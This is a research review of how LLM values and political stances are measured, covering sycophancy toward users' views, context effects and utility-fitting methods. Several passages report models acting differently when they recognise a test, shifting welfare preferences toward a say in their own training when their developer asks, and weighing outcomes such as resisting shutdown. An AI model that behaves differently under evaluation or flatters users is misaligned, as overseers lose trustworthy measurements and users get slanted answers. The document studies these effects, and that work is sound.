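| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 92% | Too few answers to compare |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | No answers |

Without information about the user, five of the six systems almost never took a position on abortion. GPT-5.5 did, and its average of 6.79 was near the middle of its range. The average was 1.6 points higher for the most favourable group of users and 2.0 points lower for the least favourable. This is one system on one topic, but it fits the idea that accommodation looks roughly symmetrical when a model has room to move both ways.

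The systems also differed in which users they would take a position with. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. A tester who scored refusals as 5, the midpoint, would describe both Claude and Gemma as centrist and miss this difference. The tester would also miss a change in Grok, whose average moved only from 5.10 in Grok 3 to 4.72 in Grok 4.3. Grok 3's answers to strongly liberal users averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3 gave them answers between 3.9 and 4.7 and still accommodated conservatives.

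Accommodation depended heavily on the topic. Every system shifted towards the user's view of pineapple on pizza, including those that refused to discuss abortion. Every system condemned Nazism, even when the user had expressed sympathy for it. On climate change, four systems gave almost the same answer to everyone. Gemma avoided answering sceptics about half the time. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, Grok's average fell from 9.64 for users who had revealed nothing to 6.78 for strong sceptics. Timoneda concludes that political restraint is a policy rather than an inability to adapt. Testers can therefore infer little about sycophancy on one topic from measuring it on another.

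Timoneda's conversations also provide some evidence on whether a model acts on what it infers about the user. After the abortion questions, the user asked the system to estimate the user's position on a scale from conservative to liberal, and the estimates followed the users' assigned identities. The user then asked about gun control, a new topic, and only Grok's answers followed the user's stated views on abortion. The other systems could identify the user's politics without this affecting their answers on gun control. That is a reason for caution about Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that models can say what a questioner wants. However, the gun control question can't detect an effect in a system that rarely answers it, and Gemma refused every time.

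Refusals limit the abortion results too. The estimate of how far Claude follows its users is based on 65 answers. When Timoneda gave the refused answers whatever scores would most weaken the effect, only GPT-5.5's accommodation on abortion remained. The users had also spent several messages discussing abortion, so a system may have been responding to the course of the conversation as well as to its impression of the user.

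### Recognising a test

The models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study usually took the questioner to be some kind of researcher. A model that recognises a test might give answers that make it look good, whatever it assumes about the researcher's politics.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, looked for this bias using a 100-item personality questionnaire. They sent the items in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch. When GPT-4 received 20 items at a time instead of one, its average neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale. Its scores on the four traits that people find desirable rose by between 0.73 and 0.96 points. The average change was 1.2 standard deviations of human scores, a very large effect.

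Given only five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could tell that they came from a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Larger batches might also change the answers in other ways, such as by giving the model earlier items to be consistent with. To check this, Salecha and colleagues sent GPT-4 single items and told it that they came from a personality survey. The effect was about as large as when they sent five items together, which suggests that recognizing the survey is enough to change the answers.

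Response bias can't fully explain the result either. A growing tendency to agree would make a model look worse on a questionnaire with only reverse items. GPT-4's scores still became more desirable on such a questionnaire, though only by about half as much.

Later research has mostly studied safety tests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that Needham and colleagues (2025) found leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use substantially better than chance. It also describes an experiment in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often the model complied with harmful requests.

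Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews the conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted remarks about being tested into the written reasoning of open models and found little effect on their behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. In a third study, models trained on documents about how tests work scored as safer without mentioning a test, so searching a model's reasoning for the word "test" can't rule out an effect.

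These findings may not carry over to political questions. A safety test or an item about whether someone is anxious or calm has an obvious good answer, but no view on taxing the rich is obviously the approved one. The problem is also hard to control for. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) points out that the boundary between the laboratory and real life is less clear for a model than for a person.

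Testers can try to avoid the problem by hiding the value in a factual question. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all the world's giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models shifted their estimates towards the good cause. In one example, an estimate below 40 million would benefit the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 called the bet an attempt to manipulate its answer and decided to ignore it, but then lowered its estimate from 54 million to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million.

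The model had detected the cue and its answer still changed, so detecting a cue doesn't guarantee that it won't affect the answer. Instructions sometimes reduce this kind of influence. In another of Betley and colleagues' tasks, coding agents marked answers labelled with the names of different models, and gave higher marks to those attributed to more capable ones. Telling the agents to be fair removed the bias from Claude Code but not from OpenAI's Codex. A question explicitly about fairness might likewise produce different behaviour from one where a bias can go unnoticed.

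### When the developer asks

Some of the clearest evidence that the questioner matters comes from tests in which a company asks its own model what the model wants. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report published with the model, Anthropic describes offering its models choices between a change that might improve their own situation, such as a say in their training, and a minor benefit to a user, such as saving several hours of work. Anthropic asked the question plainly, then with an opening sentence saying it came from the company's model welfare team, and then with an added statement that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare.

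| Model | Plain question | From the welfare team | With the note about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

The percentages show how often the model chose the change to its own situation. Anthropic's card gives the last two figures for Mythos Preview in one order in one place and reversed in another. The order here matches the card's main result and the pattern in the other models.

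Anthropic also asked each question 30 times with different wordings and option orders. Mythos Preview's answer differed from its majority answer only 8% of the time. A tester who varied only these details would have concluded that the preference was stable, yet one sentence about who was asking raised it by 24 points. The three models ranked in the same order in every version, so the comparison between them was more robust than any of the percentages.

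Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the changes it wanted differently depending on who was asking. *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, a commentary that quotes the system card, reports that input into the model's training and into its successors' deployment ranked first and second when Anthropic identified itself, but ninth and twelfth when Anthropic wasn't mentioned. The commentary suggests that the model may have been telling the welfare team what the team wanted to hear. There is another possible explanation. In the model's written reasoning, such requests seemed speculative and might carry no weight when the questioner was unknown. Asking for a say in training makes sense only if the listener can grant it, so the change in ranking could reflect a sensible judgment about the questioner's power.

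Measuring a model's internal activity doesn't avoid the problem. *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare* discusses a test of Claude Mythos 5 in which Anthropic looked for patterns associated with emotions. When the question opened with "Hello, this is an interview from the Anthropic Model Welfare team", the patterns for joy and tranquillity were stronger and those for sadness and fear were weaker. Training might have taught the model to appear content when Anthropic tests it, or the model might have inferred from the introduction that the user wasn't distressed. The commentary proposes repeating the test with a joyful user to see whether the effect reverses.

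Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 rated its circumstances very consistently across repeated interviews. Its most frequent concern was that it might answer positively only because of its training. Consistency can't settle that concern, since a model trained to reassure its developer would do so in every interview. Asking the same questions without mentioning the developer would be more informative, although a capable model may still guess who is asking.

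## Pairwise choices, fitted utilities and the surrounding task

A single answer may be easy to sway even if a model has stable values. Some researchers therefore collect thousands of simple choices and look for a consistent order across them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the strongest claim for this approach. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes, calculated how much each model valued each outcome, and concluded that value systems "have already emerged in AIs". They also varied the language, wording and layout of the prompts and found that the values hardly changed. If a model shows the same values whatever the prompt, testers have little need for a neutral context.

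### From A-or-B choices to utilities

Each outcome is a short description of something that might happen, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid hitting the Earth. Mazeika and colleagues give the model two outcomes as options A and B, tell it that they describe observations about the state of the world, and ask which implied state of the world it would prefer. The model may reply only "A" or "B". They usually send each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, and they use both orders of the options to cancel out any tendency to pick one letter.

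When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked the option labeled A in both orders, which counts as an even split between the two. It always chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues therefore interpret picking A in both orders as a sign of indifference.

A set of 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs, so the software doesn't test them all. It mostly selects outcomes that seem close in value and that it has seldom compared. Smaller studies can cover every pair. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which applies the method to 144 scenarios about education, put each of the 10,296 pairs to a model ten times.

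The next step is to turn the choices into utilities, numbers that represent how much the model values each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues use a model of choice that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome x as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), where σ(x) captures how much the valuation varies from one choice to the next. Whichever outcome gets the higher draw wins, so the probability of choosing x over y is

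P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²] )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Software searches for the means and standard deviations that best reproduce the observed choices. The means affect the formula only through their differences, so adding the same number to every mean changes nothing. Researchers therefore have to decide which outcome counts as zero.

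Suppose a model compares three outcomes: one preventable death averted, a gift of $10,000 and no change. It answers 20 times for each pair (the numbers are invented). Setting σ to 1 for every outcome, as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) does, keeps the arithmetic simple and makes the denominator √2, or about 1.41.

| Pair | Choices for the first outcome | Gap in means that fits this row |
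|---|---|---|
| $10,000 or no change | 14 of 20 (70%) | 0.74 |
| Death averted or $10,000 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 1.19 |
| Death averted or no change | 18 of 20 (90%) | 1.81 |

For the first row, Φ(0.52) is about 0.70, so the gap is 0.52 × 1.41, or about 0.74. If no change counts as zero, the first two rows put the money at 0.74 and the averted death at 0.74 + 1.19 = 1.93. With these means, the averted death should beat no change 91% of the time, close to the 90% in the third row. One set of utilities therefore fits all three comparisons. If the model had mostly chosen no change over the averted death, its preferences would have formed a cycle, and no set of means could have fitted them.

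### Coherent choices

Mazeika and colleagues found that fitted utilities predicted more of the held-out choices for more capable models, and that these models' choices formed fewer cycles. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, whereas random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting and found that saving more members of the same country, religion or species almost always had a higher utility, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998.

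These results are good evidence that capable models aren't answering at random. They don't show that a different set-up would yield the same values, because a model could be coherent in two set-ups and value different things in each. Mazeika and colleagues also simulated politicians by putting a line such as "You are Joe Biden" before the usual question, and calculated utilities from the answers. The utilities for the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. Such prompts aren't neutral, but they show that fitted utilities can depend heavily on a single line of text.

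To see whether smaller changes mattered, Mazeika and colleagues recalculated the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini after making five kinds of change:

- They translated the questions into six other languages.
- They altered capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, or added typos.
- They reworded the question, for example as "Which of these choices would you select?"
- They relabelled the options, for example as "Red" and "Blue" or 1 and 2.
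- They put the question after a long, unrelated software-engineering task.

The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, so these changes to the set-up had little effect, at least in these two models. However, each correlation covers a very mixed set of outcomes. A model that always rates an asteroid impact far below a free kayak will produce a high correlation even if its order of preference among similarly rated outcomes changes between versions.

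### How a slight preference becomes ten lives for one

The most widely repeated results from this method are exchange rates between lives. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They also found that it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, applied a similar method to newer models and found that, of these, only Grok 4 Fast was roughly egalitarian across race and sex.

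To calculate such a rate, Mazeika and colleagues first find the utility of saving different numbers of people from each group. They then fit a curve to the results, in which N is the number of people and a and b are constants for the group:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The exchange rate is the number of people from group 1 whose utility equals that of one person from group 2. If both groups have the same a, this number is

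N = exp[ (b₂ − b₁) / a ]

A large exchange rate can reflect a fairly weak preference, because the exponential can turn a small gap in utility into a large rate. Suppose a is 0.2 and the gap b₂ − b₁ is 0.46 (again, invented numbers). The rate is then exp(2.3), or about ten lives for one. But with σ equal to 1, the model picks group 2 in only about 63% of choices between one life from each group.

The rate is also sensitive to small changes in the gap. A rewording that widened the gap by 0.2 would raise the rate from 10 to 27, and one that narrowed it by 0.2 would lower the rate to about 3.7. Changes of that size could easily go unnoticed in a correlation across hundreds of outcomes. The robustness checks therefore support the broad order of the utilities much better than they support any particular exchange rate.

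Another difficulty is that the prompt presents the options as observations about the world and asks about the implied state of the world, so a model may consider what else each option suggests. For example, news that ten people in a poor country survived a serious illness might suggest that the country's hospitals have improved. A model could prefer that news without valuing those ten people more than ten people elsewhere.

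### Letting the model express no preference

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities may depend on forcing it to choose. They had GPT-4o compare lives from the 11 countries in Mazeika and colleagues' analysis on a rating scale instead of by choosing one of two letters. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on average. When they added a midpoint labelled "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored 0.50.

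Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences are largely responses to how the question is asked. Their experiment clearly shows that the hierarchy appeared only when the format required one, but it is less clear that GPT-4o has no bias between countries. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such a preference if asked directly. A model could have learned to say that all lives are equal and still favour one country when it has to choose. This would matter in a task that forces a choice, such as deciding which of two patients gets the last hospital bed.

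Offering unequal numbers of lives could test whether the midpoint reflects real indifference. A model that still picks the midpoint between saving one person and saving a thousand is probably avoiding the question. The experiment also can't show how far the exchange rates would change, because Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings instead of fitting utility curves.

Khan and colleagues also ran an experiment that was closer to the way people use models. Five models compared job cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The researchers told the models that they were hiring managers, job applicants or career coaches. The role shouldn't change which letter a model prefers, but it significantly affected the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions. Asking for reasons before the rating also affected three of the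 six. This suggests that choices between pairs can depend on the task as well as on the answer options.

### The same choice in five tasks

Trhlik and colleagues tested the effect of the task on a much larger scale. In the robustness checks by Mazeika and colleagues, the model always answered the same bare question, even when a software task came first. Trhlik and colleagues instead had the model pick an option while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. In a fifth version, which they call neutral, the model only had to compare the options and choose one.

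The prompts for the four writing tasks begin with a line such as "You are writing a reddit post." After the options, another line tells the model to carry out the task and choose. The model can write up to 768 tokens before it names its choice on the last line. In all five versions, including the neutral one, a system message forbids the model from calling the options equal or refusing to choose. So even the neutral version contains instructions, and they rule out the answer that GPT-4o always gave when Khan and colleagues allowed it.

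The study covers Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models made more than 1.2 million choices across two experiments.

In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four are subjective: which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people and a more interesting culture. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, have established measures. For every trait and every pair of contexts, the researchers tested whether the context made a significant difference to which countries won. They used only the roughly 80% of choices that stayed the same when the countries swapped places.

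They compared the effect of context with that of two other changes, using Llama-3.3-70B. Each cell in this table is one significance test.

| What changed | Cells with a significant shift |
|---|---|
| Context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

With a significance threshold of 5%, chance alone would produce about the same share of positive results as the changes in temperature did. Context clearly had a larger effect than temperature or wording. But the wording test was mild. Trhlik and colleagues tried only one alternative, with changes such as replacing "writing" with "composing", so a bolder rewording might have had more effect.

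Across all five models, context produced a significant shift in 111 of 300 cells (37%). The figure ranged from 25% for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Context affected subjective traits only somewhat more often than the other two, at 40% compared with 31%.

### Where the bare question falls

An earlier audit of GPT-4o-mini by Kerche, Zook and Graham found that it favoured the richer countries of the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues measured this bias as the average rank of the southern countries minus that of the northern ones, so a positive number means that northern countries ranked higher. The maximum is 7.5. On the subjective traits, Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned towards the South. But relative to its own average, every model moved towards the North with the neutral prompt and towards the South with the vlog.

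A tester who used only the bare question would therefore have overestimated how much these models favour the North, compared with their average over the five contexts. The figures for Llama-3.3-70B on the subjective traits show how much of this is due to the vlog:

| Context | Northern advantage, original wording | Northern advantage, alternative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
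| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The neutral prompt gave the highest figure with the original wording, only 0.07 above the news article, and the news article gave the highest with the alternative wording. The bare question is near the northern end in both columns, but four of the five contexts are fairly close together and the vlog is far from all of them. For this model, the results are clearer evidence that the vlog is unusual than that the bare question is.

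The vlog result may not reflect the model's own preferences. Trhlik and colleagues chose writing tasks because, unlike an instruction to play a character, a task doesn't assign the model a persona. But a vlog script needs a speaker, and the model writes it in the first person for the user to deliver. When it writes that Brazil has better vibes than Switzerland, it may be predicting what a popular vlogger would say. A Reddit post raises a similar problem, since the model may write what would suit the forum. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects.

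A tester could try to separate them by letting the model finish the script and then asking which country it would choose itself. The follow-up question has its own context, but a large difference between the two answers would suggest that the script expressed someone else's view. The distinction matters less to people concerned about what models tell the public, because viewers hear the same script either way.

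### A stable order with movement inside it

In the second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method with 50 outcomes covering human life, money, animals, the powers of AI systems, the model's own survival and world events. Each model compared each of the 1,225 pairs 20 times in each context, ten times in each order, and the researchers fitted a separate set of utilities for each context.

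The overall order was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between two contexts. Yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly in at least one of the ten comparisons between contexts. In a single comparison, 21.9% did. The correlation stayed high because the outcomes range from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease and the changes in rank were usually small. On average, an outcome moved 2.5 places out of 50 between two contexts.

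The rankings from the Reddit context differed most from the others, by an average of 3.0 places. Those from the neutral prompt differed by 2.7, and those from the news article, school essay and vlog by about 2.3 each (averages calculated from the published differences between contexts). If a tester could use only one context to approximate all five, any of those last three would have been better than the neutral prompt. The vlog, which was very unusual in the country experiment, was no further from the rest here than the school essay was.

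How often outcomes changed rank also depended on their subject. Between two contexts, 34% of the outcomes about animals changed rank significantly, compared with 24% of those about human life and 7% of those about world events. Some of the changes among the human-life outcomes probably occurred because the model was ranking things it values almost equally. Seven of these outcomes describe one death averted in different regions of the world. A model that valued all lives equally would have a seven-way tie, so even a slight effect of context could change the order.

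Ranks can be misleading, as Trhlik and colleagues found in a further experiment where nine models wrote articles, posts and scripts on 100 topics. The models' order on emotion and personality scores changed considerably between contexts. But the scores were close together, and their median difference from a reference text was only 0.3 percentage points.

They also list self-preservation among the least stable subjects, but the evidence is limited. The experiment had only four outcomes of this kind, including stopping an attempt to shut the model down. Moving one of four items by two places reduces the rank correlation from 1 to 0.40, the lowest figure for Mistral. Qwen and both Llama models put the four outcomes in the same order in every context, although their positions relative to the other 46 outcomes sometimes changed.

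### How much did the exchange rates move?

Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates between outcomes changed by a factor of 2.47 at the median. They calculated a rate for each pair of outcomes in each of the five contexts and divided the largest of the five rates by the smallest. But they define an exchange rate differently from Mazeika and colleagues. They set the utility of "no change" to zero and divide one outcome's mean utility by the other's, ignoring any minus sign:

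rate = |μ(x) / μ(y)|

This ratio doesn't measure how many lives in one region equal one life in another, because each outcome involves only one death averted or one year of life added. It would do so only if utility rose in proportion to the number of lives, but the curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted rise much more slowly.

The ratio also depends on the choice of zero, as the earlier three-outcome example shows. The averted death had a utility of 1.93 and the money 0.74, so the rate was 2.6. Suppose that in another context the model likes "no change" better by 0.5 and nothing else changes. Both utilities, measured from "no change", fall by 0.5, to 1.43 and 0.24, and the rate rises to about 5.9, even though the model still prefers the averted death to the money in 80% of choices. When the lower utility is close to zero, a very small shift can multiply the rate many times.

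This could easily have happened in the experiment. Trhlik and colleagues note that Mistral strongly disliked the status quo in the Reddit context, and a change like that alters all of the model's ratios at once. Unstable ratios may also explain why the largest changes were so extreme. The tenth of outcome pairs that moved most changed by a factor of 22 or more, averaged over the five models.

Dividing the largest of five rates by the smallest also exaggerates the typical difference between contexts, and random variation alone would make that ratio greater than 1. On average, two contexts differed by a smaller factor, 1.55 for the median pair of outcomes.

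In a second calculation, Trhlik and colleagues compared lives with gifts of $1 million and $100 million. This avoids some of these problems because the utilities of such large gifts are less likely to be close to zero. The rate between money and a life still changed by a median factor of 1.89. This is probably a better guide to the effect of context than 2.47, although it also depends on where zero is.

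The models' written reasoning accounts for part of the effect. Mazeika and colleagues let models answer only with a letter, so Trhlik and colleagues repeated the second experiment on Qwen without the reasoning. Qwen's median change in exchange rates fell from a factor of 2.33 to 1.36, and the share of significant changes in rank fell from 29.4% to 18.8%. The factor for money and lives was still 1.79. In the country experiment, removing the reasoning from Llama-3.3-70B reduced the difference between the neutral prompt and the vlog from 2.0 places to 1.0. But the number of significant cells rose from 22 to 41 of 60, because the model's choices became more consistent, which made smaller differences easier to detect.

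So context has an effect even when the model doesn't write first, but writing first can make the effect larger. This is a problem when applying the results of one-letter tests to real use, where models usually write first.

These experiments support a limited version of the claim that models have coherent values. All five models ranked nuclear war and mass extinction near the bottom in every context, and a tester could probably find this with almost any prompt. But nearly everyone would agree with that ranking, so a tester learns little from it about how one model's values differ from another's.

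Closer choices are more informative, and the context can change their outcome. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 weighed preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself against averting one death. When writing a school essay, it ranked the restriction on AI above averting a death in six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other three contexts. A tester who asked only the bare question would have concluded that Claude put the human life first in all seven regions.

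## Realistic user requests as the baseline

If the surrounding task changes a model's answers, testers could use the tasks that people bring to it. These prompts would still influence the model, but the results would describe what users receive. This approach treats "neutral" as typical, so testers need a fair sample of user requests rather than a prompt that has no influence.

### Three sources of prompts

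In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Ilias Chalkidis compares three ways to get realistic prompts: taking them from logs of real conversations, inserting topics into templates, and having a language model write them.

Logs are the most realistic source, but the tester can't choose what they contain. Chalkidis searched public logs for prompts on climate change, immigration, the adoption of AI, and the conflicts over Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and found 1,313. Sorting these by topic, kind of request and the user's slant gave 54 groups, and only seven had more than 50 prompts. Only nine prompts asked for writing about immigration. Only four prompts of any kind concerned the US and Israeli strikes on Iran, because the logs are older than that conflict.

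Templates such as "Write an essay about X" let the tester cover every topic equally. But few real requests split neatly into a reusable frame and a topic, so the resulting prompts can be stilted, as in "What is your take on the climate change and the appropriate policy response?"

Prompts written by a model offer the same control and can sound more natural. One such prompt in Chalkidis's study is "what's the legal difference between economic migrants and refugees?" But these prompts may reflect how the model imitates users rather than how users actually write.

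### Templates from real requests

For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) made templates from real requests. They began with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of conversations and removed those that weren't in English or were clearly off topic, such as messages about programming. They then used GPT-4 to pick out about 32,100 messages on politics, grouped similar ones with software, and drew 212 issues from the groups.

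About 8,700 of the political messages asked for help with writing. Four graduate students replaced the issue in each with a placeholder and removed anything that favoured a side, but kept the original spelling. A request for "a positive poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for "a poeem" about whatever issue the tester inserts. This produced 3,916 different templates. Combining them with neutral, positive and negative versions of each issue gives almost 2.5 million prompts.

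The researchers used 1,000 of the templates to test eight models, which wrote five texts for each prompt. A judge model scored each text from 1 (only favourable to the issue) to 5 (only unfavourable), with 3 for neutral or ambivalent texts and a separate label for refusals. The judge's scores often differed from human labels on whether a text was "only" or "mostly" favourable or unfavourable, but they hardly ever marked a favourable text as unfavourable.

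Röttger and colleagues say that a model has a default stance on an issue if at least half of the texts it writes get the same score when the issue is neutrally worded. Every model had one on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212, although 69 of these stances were neutral. On the other 111 issues, it usually took a side without being asked. Few people would want balance on some of these, such as domestic violence, but it also wrote very favourably about gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions.

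These stances also showed up when the prompts were slanted. The models mostly wrote for or against an issue as instructed. But on issues where GPT-4o-mini's texts were more often wholly favourable by default, it less often wrote wholly unfavourable ones on request (a correlation of −0.65). The tendency measured with neutral prompts therefore seems to persist under other prompts. Part of the correlation may come from the issues themselves, since some positions, such as helping the homeless, are hard for anyone to argue against.

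The researchers compared the models' positions on 20 issues with those of American visitors to a website where people vote on political questions. On 17 of the issues, all the models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly split (−0.04 on a scale from −1 to +1), while the models scored about −0.5. The models' score is the share of favourable texts minus the share of unfavourable ones, so a mild lean that recurs in many texts looks extreme next to a divided public, and the gap doesn't mean that the models oppose the death penalty more strongly.

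### The same topics in two kinds of prompt

Chalkidis extended this approach from requests for writing to requests for information and opinions, then checked whether templates distort the result. The study uses 2,700 templated prompts and 2,700 written by Claude Opus 4.8, spread evenly over the six topics, the three kinds of request and three slants.

Three people and three models first ranked the prompts in sets of three, one from each source, by how likely a real person was to have typed them.

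| Share of first places | Real | Templated | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39.2% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Models | 39.5% | 15.5% | 45.0% |

Compared with the people, the models distinguished the templated prompts from the others more clearly and agreed with each other far more. A model under test might therefore recognise a template as artificial, though Chalkidis did not examine whether this changes its answers. But the models are imperfect judges of realism, since they ranked the model-written prompts as more realistic than the real ones.

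GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 then answered both sets. Three judge models placed each answer between the two sides of its topic, on a scale from −2 to +2. The neutral prompts covered 18 combinations of topic and kind of request. On these, GPT 5.4 mini's average distance from neutral was 0.48 with the templated prompts and 0.07 with the model-written ones. Grok's averages were 0.36 and 0.05. The templated prompts produced the larger lean in 14 of the 18 combinations for GPT 5.4 mini and in 15 for Grok.

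Chalkidis attributes the difference to the text inserted into the templates, because the answers leaned in the direction that text suggested. "The climate change and the appropriate policy response" suggests a problem that calls for action, and "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" seems to invite criticism of Russia. These two topics account for 85% of the difference in GPT 5.4 mini. On the other four topics, the two kinds of prompt differed by only about 0.1 on average, so a template may introduce little bias if its topic's name doesn't favor a side. Some of the neutral wordings in IssueBench may have the same problem, since "environmental sustainability" sounds like a good thing.

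However, the model-written prompts could hide a lean that the model has. Chalkidis told Claude that a neutral writing request asks for "balanced, nuanced, even-handed content" and that a neutral request for an opinion comes from someone who sees merit on both sides. A model that gives a balanced reply to such a prompt is following instructions. Many of the neutral requests for information concern a narrow fact, such as what the Kyoto Protocol was, which leaves little room for a stance.

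The largest gaps fit this explanation. For writing about climate change, GPT 5.4 mini's lean towards urgent action was 1.56 with templates and 0.06 with prompts that asked for balance. For writing about Ukraine, its lean towards the Ukrainian side was 1.36 and 0.02, respectively. In each case, the better estimate probably lies between the two figures. The logs contain 40 neutral requests for writing about climate change, which would be enough for a rough check.

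Slanted prompts gave less consistent results. GPT 5.4 mini's answers to the two kinds differed by 0.41 on average, but the templates sometimes made it look more accommodating to the user and sometimes less.

### Questionnaires built from user queries

Testers can also put realistic content into a questionnaire. *Established Psychometric vs. Ecologically Valid Questionnaires* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares standard tests of values and personality with Value Portrait, a set of 520 items based on questions that people had sent to chatbots or advice forums. Each item pairs a question with a possible reply, and the model rates how similar the reply is to its own thoughts. In one item, someone asks about wedding etiquette when the fiancé's father is close to death, and the reply recommends cancelling for now.

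Forty-six people rated the replies and completed standard questionnaires. If people who scored high on conformity tended to identify with a reply, agreement with it counts as a sign of conformity.

Ten models took both Value Portrait and a standard 40-item questionnaire. Their scores on the ten values differed between the two tests by an average of 0.74 points on a six-point scale. The order of the values was more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.61, partly because concern for others ranked high in both tests. For five personality traits, the average correlation was only 0.26. Both average correlations were calculated from the published figures for each model.

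Choi and colleagues also found that the realistic items measured values more precisely, with confidence intervals averaging 0.72 points wide, compared with 1.34 for the standard items. But Value Portrait has at least seven times as many items per value. If its items were as consistent as the standard ones, the intervals should have shrunk by a factor of about √7, or 2.6, but they shrank by only 1.9. So the extra precision comes from the number of items, and each realistic item is probably noisier than a standard one.

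Value Portrait suggests that the standard tests create a false impression of stable values, because models recognise what the items measure and answer accordingly. Items for the same value had an average correlation of 0.44 in the standard questionnaire and 0.22 in Value Portrait. A simpler explanation for some of this difference is that standard items for one value often resemble each other, while real questions differ in many ways, so even a respondent with stable values would answer the real questions less uniformly.

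Only the content of these items is realistic. The models had to choose one of six phrases, and users don't ask chatbots to rate a stranger's advice this way. A model might endorse cancelling the wedding here but give different advice if a user asked it directly.

### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both test for political bias with open-ended requests. OpenAI took its topics from American party platforms and cultural disputes. Its grader, GPT-5, checks replies for one-sided coverage, personal opinions and unjustified refusals, and whether they dismiss or amplify the user's view. Bias scores reached 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, both older models, on a scale where 1 is the worst. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower.

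OpenAI also applied its grading to a sample of real traffic, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. That figure counts every response, including recipes and code. In the logs behind IssueBench, about 1.8% of messages were political. If ChatGPT's traffic is similar, 0.01% of all responses would be about one in 180 of the political ones, which is still low but much less remarkable.

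*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests. One prompt in a pair might ask for an argument for a Democratic health policy, and the other for a Republican one. A grader checks whether the two replies are equally helpful, detailed and well supported, so the test doesn't need a neutral prompt.

| Model | Even-handed pairs | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
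| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its own |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its own |

Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably affect the result. The five-point gap between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is therefore between a model given instructions on political balance and a model given none. Sonnet 4.5's score describes what people get in Claude's own app, but a company that builds on the model may write different instructions.

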